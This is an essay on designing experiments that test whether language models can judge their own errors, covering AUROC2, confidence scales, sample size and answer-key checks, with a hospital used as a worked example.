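The most direct test reverses the order in Park and colleagues' experiment. The researcher first finishes the self-assessment training, then teaches the model a random half of a set of invented facts and asks about all of them. If the model learned only to recognise difficult kinds of question, it should be equally confident about the taught and untaught facts, but if its reports draw on an internal signal, it should be more confident about the taught ones. The researcher could also teach the model wrong answers to some of the questions. If the signal is output consistency, the model should be as confident about those answers as about the correct ones it was taught.

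## Designing an experiment from a chosen definition

A researcher who has chosen a definition should ask what the simplest system would be that could get a good score without the ability. Her experiment is only useful if that system would fail it. For each of the four views, here are a suitable task, the likeliest rival explanation of a good score, and a control that rules it out:

| View | Task | Rival explanation | Control | Statistic | What a positive result permits her to say |
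|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Give a probability with every answer | The system repeats its usual accuracy | Easy and hard sets, without saying which is which | Reliability term for each set | "Its probabilities can be taken at face value on questions like these" |
| Telling right answers from wrong ones | Rate confidence in every answer | It judges by topic | Compare answers within one topic | AUROC2 within topics | "Its ratings show which answers to doubt" |
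| Acting on uncertainty | Answer or pass, for points | It passes out of habit | Forced answers on random trials, and several penalties | Points gained over passing at random | "It makes better choices by using its uncertainty" |
| Access to internal states | Predict its own errors | An outsider could predict them as well | Observers with the same record and computing power | Lead over the best observer | "It has information about itself that these observers lack" |

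Outperforming observers doesn't establish that a system has second-order representation. To establish that, the experimenter would also need conditions that distinguish an altered internal state from one that is merely unusual.

### A hospital's question

Suppose a hospital wants to find out whether a particular model can predict which medical questions it will get wrong. The experiment should mainly measure how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration matters less, because the hospital can correct the model's confidence percentages using its past results.

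"Will get wrong" could mean a forecast made before answering or a judgment of a finished answer. The hospital can let the model answer everything and send the doubtful answers to a doctor, so the researcher chooses judgments of finished answers. The hospital could also ask a different model which answers to doubt, so she adds the outside observer from the fourth view.

She then needs questions that the model often gets wrong. Ten specialists each write 100 new multiple-choice questions in their own field. She uses six fields for development, which includes choosing the instructions and giving the observers examples of the model's work. She keeps the other four for the test, and neither the model nor the observers see those questions beforehand. She holds out whole fields because Yax and colleagues found that a predictor can do very well on topics like those it trained on and much worse on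 others.

She aims for about 70% accuracy, which would give 280 right answers and 120 wrong ones in the test. If the model gets 90% of the development questions right, she asks the other four specialists for harder questions. She doesn't pick individual questions that this model or a similar one has failed, because that would make the model look overconfident.

### Four sources of confidence

| Source | How to obtain it | Main weakness | View it serves best |
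|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number after the answer | Models use only a few numbers | Calibration, and access to internal states |
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave its chosen option | Often unavailable, and less useful after long reasoning | Telling right from wrong |
| Repeated sampling | Ask the question ten times and count how often the answers agree | Costly, and blind to consistent mistakes | Telling right from wrong |
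| Choices | Let the model pass | Only one yes or no per question | Acting on uncertainty |

Token probability is the probability a model assigns to a token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a multiple-choice test, the relevant token is usually the letter of the chosen option. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared this probability with stated confidence in nine models, using 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. In every model, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC was 0.87 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence, and 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, compared with 0.51.

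Those models answered without reasoning first. Models that reason at length may have settled on an answer well before they write the final letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 100% even if doubts came up earlier in the reasoning. Kumaran could obtain token probabilities for two reasoning models, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than the token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

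Repeated sampling is not always worth the extra computation. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. A score based on the probabilities for the first token of a single answer did better than agreement among ten samples in five of the six combinations of model and question set, and about equally well in the sixth. Many sampling scores are also not probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked in the usual way. For this reason, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling scores mainly by AUROC.

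On the fourth view, token probabilities and repeated samples have the same weakness as classifiers trained on activations, since they may carry information that the model can't use. Stated confidence and choices at least reflect information it can use. The researcher therefore makes stated confidence her main measure and records token probabilities where she can. If the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does, the hospital should use them.

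### Choosing the scale

Most studies use a rating scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models use few of the numbers on that scale. They tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 to 68% of its answers, and about 79% of those were right. In a thousand answers, roughly 680 would have the top rating, and about 140 of those would be wrong. A hospital couldn't use the ratings to find those 140, because the other 540 would have the same rating.

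Dai and Wang then changed the scale. These are averages over the six models and an additional small one:

| Scale | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

Every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. Going from 101 numbers to 21 loses little, since about nine in ten ratings on the longer scale were multiples of five. The shorter scale also seems to reduce the models' tendency to reuse a few numbers. On general knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ratings were about as varied as if it had used three numbers equally often on the 0–100 scale and seven on the 0–20 scale.

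Irregular scales worked badly. When Dai and Wang asked models for a rating from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the range. A scale from 60 to 100 reduced GPT-5.2's M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.69.

The advantage of 0–20 is less certain than it looks in the table. Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings instead of a two-way decision, the flaw that led Cacioli to drop M-ratio for open-ended questions. They also counted a rating as high only if it was above a fixed share of the scale, such as 90%. On the 0–10 scale, only a 10 passes that cut-off, which may be why the coarser scales did worse. The cut-off matters less for comparing 0–20 with 0–100, because ratings of 95% and 100% pass on both. The accuracy figures are also odd, since GPT-5.2 got only 78% of a set of school mathematics problems right, while GPT-4 had scored 92% on the same set in 2023.

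It would be sensible to try both scales on the development questions and keep the one with the higher AUROC2. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes two other ways of asking that the researcher could also try. The model can give its two best answers with a probability for each, or divide 100% among all the options. Both methods make the model assign a probability to an answer other than its first choice.

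### The payoff

The researcher chooses the 0–20 scale and tells the model that each step counts as five percentage points. She also tells it that she will grade the ratings with the Brier score, so that reporting its actual confidence gives the best expected score.

In a separate session she tests whether the model uses its uncertainty to decide which questions to answer, with the payoff from zxsimon's bet (1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for passing). If the model answered all 400 questions, it would score 280 − 480 = −200. If it passed on 200 and got 180 of the others right, it would score 180 − 80 = 100. Passing on 200 at random would average 140 − 240 = −100, so its choice of questions would have gained 200 points. She repeats the session with a larger penalty, and each time requires the model to answer a random third of the questions.

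These choices are a secondary result. A model that answers everything at a loss may still have ratings that the hospital can use.

### The outside observers

One observer is a model with similar medical skill from another company, and the other is a simple classifier that sees only the wording of the question. To make the comparison fair, the researcher gives both observers and the tested model the same record of the tested model's graded answers from the development fields. In the test, the other company's model also sees each answer and any reasoning the tested model has written, since anyone could read those.

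She compares the model's AUROC2 with the AUROC of each observer's predictions on all 400 questions. Comparing them only on questions where the model and an observer disagree would distort the model's lead over that observer.

### Checking the answer key

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but people have to check the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the questions and the model's true AUROC2 is 0.75. About 14 of its 280 right answers will then count as wrong. If its confidence in those is typical of its right answers, the measured AUROC2 will be

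(120 × 0.75 + 14 × 0.5) / 134 = 0.72.

A faulty answer key distorts AUROC2 more on an easy test. If the model got 364 of 400 questions right, the same faulty key would mark 18 correct answers as wrong, in addition to the 36 real errors, and AUROC2 would fall from 0.75 to 0.67.

Two doctors should therefore check every question before the model sees it, and drop any on which they can't agree. Checking only the confident answers that the key marks wrong would take less work, but it would find only the mistakes in the key that count against the model. The researcher should also read a sample of the replies to check that the program picked out the right letter and rating.

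### How many questions?

The precision of an AUROC2 depends on the number of right answers, *n_r*, and the number of wrong ones, *n_w*. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, use a formula from James Hanley and Barbara McNeil. If *A* is the AUROC2, the standard error (SE), which is the typical size of the chance error, is given by

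SE² = (*Q*₁ − *A*²)/*n_w* + (*Q*₂ − *A*²)/*n_r*,

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) is the chance that two random right answers both get higher confidence than a random wrong one, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) is the chance that one random right answer beats two random wrong ones.

For *A* = 0.75, *Q*₁ is 0.6, *Q*₂ is 0.643 and *A*² is 0.5625. With 280 right answers and 120 wrong ones,

SE² = 0.0375/120 + 0.0804/280 = 0.0006,

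so the standard error is about 0.0245. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, and the researcher would report an AUROC2 of 0.75 ± 0.05. This is precise enough to show that the model sorts its answers better than chance. Calculating AUROC2 separately in each of the four fields and averaging the results gives almost the same standard error, so she can control for topic at little cost.

Suppose the hospital also wants to compare two models and would care about a difference of 0.05. If each model answers its own set of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.0245 = 0.035. The margin of error is then 0.068, and she would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05.

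She can do better by giving both models the same questions. If a question is misleading, it will tend to hurt both AUROC2s, and the shared error partly cancels when she subtracts one from the other. If *r* is the correlation between the two estimates,

SE² of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂.

| Design | SE of the difference | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
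|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 0.035 | 30% | 1,500 for each model |
| Same questions, *r* = 0.5 | 0.024 | 53% | 750 |
| Same questions, *r* = 0.8 | 0.015 | 90% | 300 |

The gain will probably be smaller for two language models than for two medical tests. When two tests are given to the same patients, the same people are ill for both. Two models get different questions wrong, so their estimation errors are less correlated. She should estimate *r* from the development questions.

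When *pROC*, a standard statistics package, resamples the data to compare two sets of scores for the same patients, it keeps the numbers of ill and healthy people fixed by default. That makes no sense when each model has its own right and wrong answers. Instead, she should draw 400 questions at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and take both models' answers and ratings for each. She then recalculates both AUROC2s and their difference, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is her interval. Comparing the model with an outside observer is simpler because both judge the same answers. Bentegeac and colleagues used DeLong's test, a standard test for this kind of comparison, to compare stated confidence with token probability.

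Ratings that cluster on a few numbers may call for more questions. For two weakly correlated tests, Emir and colleagues calculate that detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 takes 2,807 cases in each group with continuous scores and 3,709 with ratings in a few categories. They used a different formula for each kind of data, which may explain part of the difference.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

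Before the test, the researcher writes down her main statistic, the average AUROC2 within the four fields, and the smallest lead over an observer that would matter to the hospital, say 0.05. She also decides how to handle refusals and missing ratings, because if she decided later, she could improve the result without meaning to by dropping them.

To conclude that the model has no advantage, she needs the whole interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A lead that isn't statistically significant is not enough. With 400 questions and *r* = 0.5, the margin is 0.048, so the interval would fit in that range only if the measured lead were almost exactly zero. She would need more questions to support a negative conclusion.

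She could add two checks from an earlier method that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes and adapts. The first is a null test, in which she runs the same model twice and analyses the results as if they came from different models. If she often finds a "difference", her method is faulty. The second is a positive control, a case with a known effect. She could scramble a third of the model's ratings and confirm that her analysis detects the damage.

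### When the model has seen the test

Published exam questions may be in a model's training text, along with the answers. Suppose the model has memorised 200 of the 400 questions. It gets all of those right and rates them 20 out of 20. It gets 80 of the others right and 120 wrong, and its lower ratings for these have nothing to do with whether it is right. Its AUROC2 will be

(200 × 1 + 80 × 0.5) / 280 = 0.86.

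On new questions, which are the ones the hospital cares about, AUROC2 would be 0.5, so the specialists write the questions from scratch. If the researcher has to use a published exam, she should include some new questions and report their AUROC2 separately.

A model may also have read about tests like this one. If it has learned that language models are overconfident, it might take a few points off every rating, which would improve its calibration without any self-assessment. This would hardly affect a study of sorting, because the ranking of its answers would stay the same. The problem is greater if the model has read that chatbots do badly on drug doses and gives those questions low ratings. Those ratings could be useful, but a rival model that had read the same articles could give the same ratings, and the comparison with observers should reveal this.

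With the payoff, a model might pass on a few questions because sensible participants do so in published experiments. The sessions with different penalties help expose such imitation.

### Wording and reasoning

Small changes in the instructions can change the confidence ratings. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 nano was about 3 points less confident when the two possible diagnoses were identified by name rather than by letter. Instructions can also be ambiguous. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely certain, so a model that took "uncertainty" literally would reverse the scale.

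The researcher should choose her wording on the development questions only. If she tried ten equally good wordings on the test questions, each with an independent chance error of 0.0245, the best would look about 0.04 better than it really was. (The errors would partly coincide on the same questions, which would make the inflation smaller.)

She can then run the test with several wordings to see whether the result holds, but the added wordings don't count as extra questions. Suppose she uses five wordings, giving 2,000 answers, and results for the same question correlate at 0.8. For an average such as accuracy, the standard error is √(1 + 4 × 0.8) = 2.05 times what it would be for 2,000 separate questions, so her 2,000 answers give about as much precision as 480 separate questions. The same applies to repeated samples, and *evalci* (2026) notes that the correct standard errors can be more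 than three times the ones researchers usually report. When she resamples, she should draw whole questions, with all their wordings and repeats.

She must also decide when the model may reason. If it reasons between answering and rating, it may solve the problem again and give a low rating because it got a different answer. The rating would then partly measure its skill at checking. That might suit the hospital, but it would change what she can conclude. In this study the model reasons, answers, and then immediately rates its answer. If she wanted forecasts made before answering, she would have to prevent reasoning altogether, because the model could otherwise solve the question first and judge its solution.

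### Two designs that fail

Nazzal wrote 45 short cases of patients with either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression, and varied how strongly the evidence pointed to one diagnosis. Each case appeared in three wordings. Thirty-six of the cases had a right answer, which gave 108 scored answers. GPT-4.1 nano got 93.5% of them right, with an AUROC2 of 0.876.

The design is careful in many ways, but an accuracy of 93.5% on 108 answers leaves only seven errors, five of them from the same three cases. Even if the answers were independent, chance could move the AUROC2 by about 0.09 either way. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC2 was undefined. Nazzal acknowledges that stronger models will need a harder test.

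More wordings wouldn't help, and collecting 120 errors at this accuracy would take about 1,850 cases, so harder cases are the better fix. But Nazzal's right answers depend on the weights given to each symptom when the cases were written, and a doctor might reasonably disagree with those weights when the evidence is finely balanced. The harder cases should therefore come from real patients whose diagnosis later became clear.

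Boie and colleagues asked six models 2,000 questions, but only 100 in each of 20 medical specialties. Averaged over the models, the expected calibration error ranged from 4.1 points for skin to 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine. They conclude that calibration depends on the specialty and that researchers should report it for each one.

That may well be true, but the threefold difference compares the best and worst of twenty noisy results. With 100 questions per specialty, a model whose true accuracy was 89% in all twenty would still typically score about 12 points higher in its best specialty than in its worst. If its confidence stayed the same, its calibration would appear to vary by a similar amount. Averaging over six models reduces the effect of chance, but by less than if each model had answered different questions. Some of the variation is probably real, because GPT-5's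 accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across specialties, and chance alone would produce about 2.8.

A researcher could repair the design by treating these results as a pilot and retesting the two specialties at the extremes with 400 new questions each, which would reduce the margin of error on the difference in accuracy to about 4 points. If social and preventive medicine still came out much worse, she could tell the hospital to be more careful with the model's confidence there. To study how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a specialty, she would also need harder questions, because at 89% accuracy, 100 questions give only 11 errors, and an AUROC2 of 0.75 would have a margin of 0.13.
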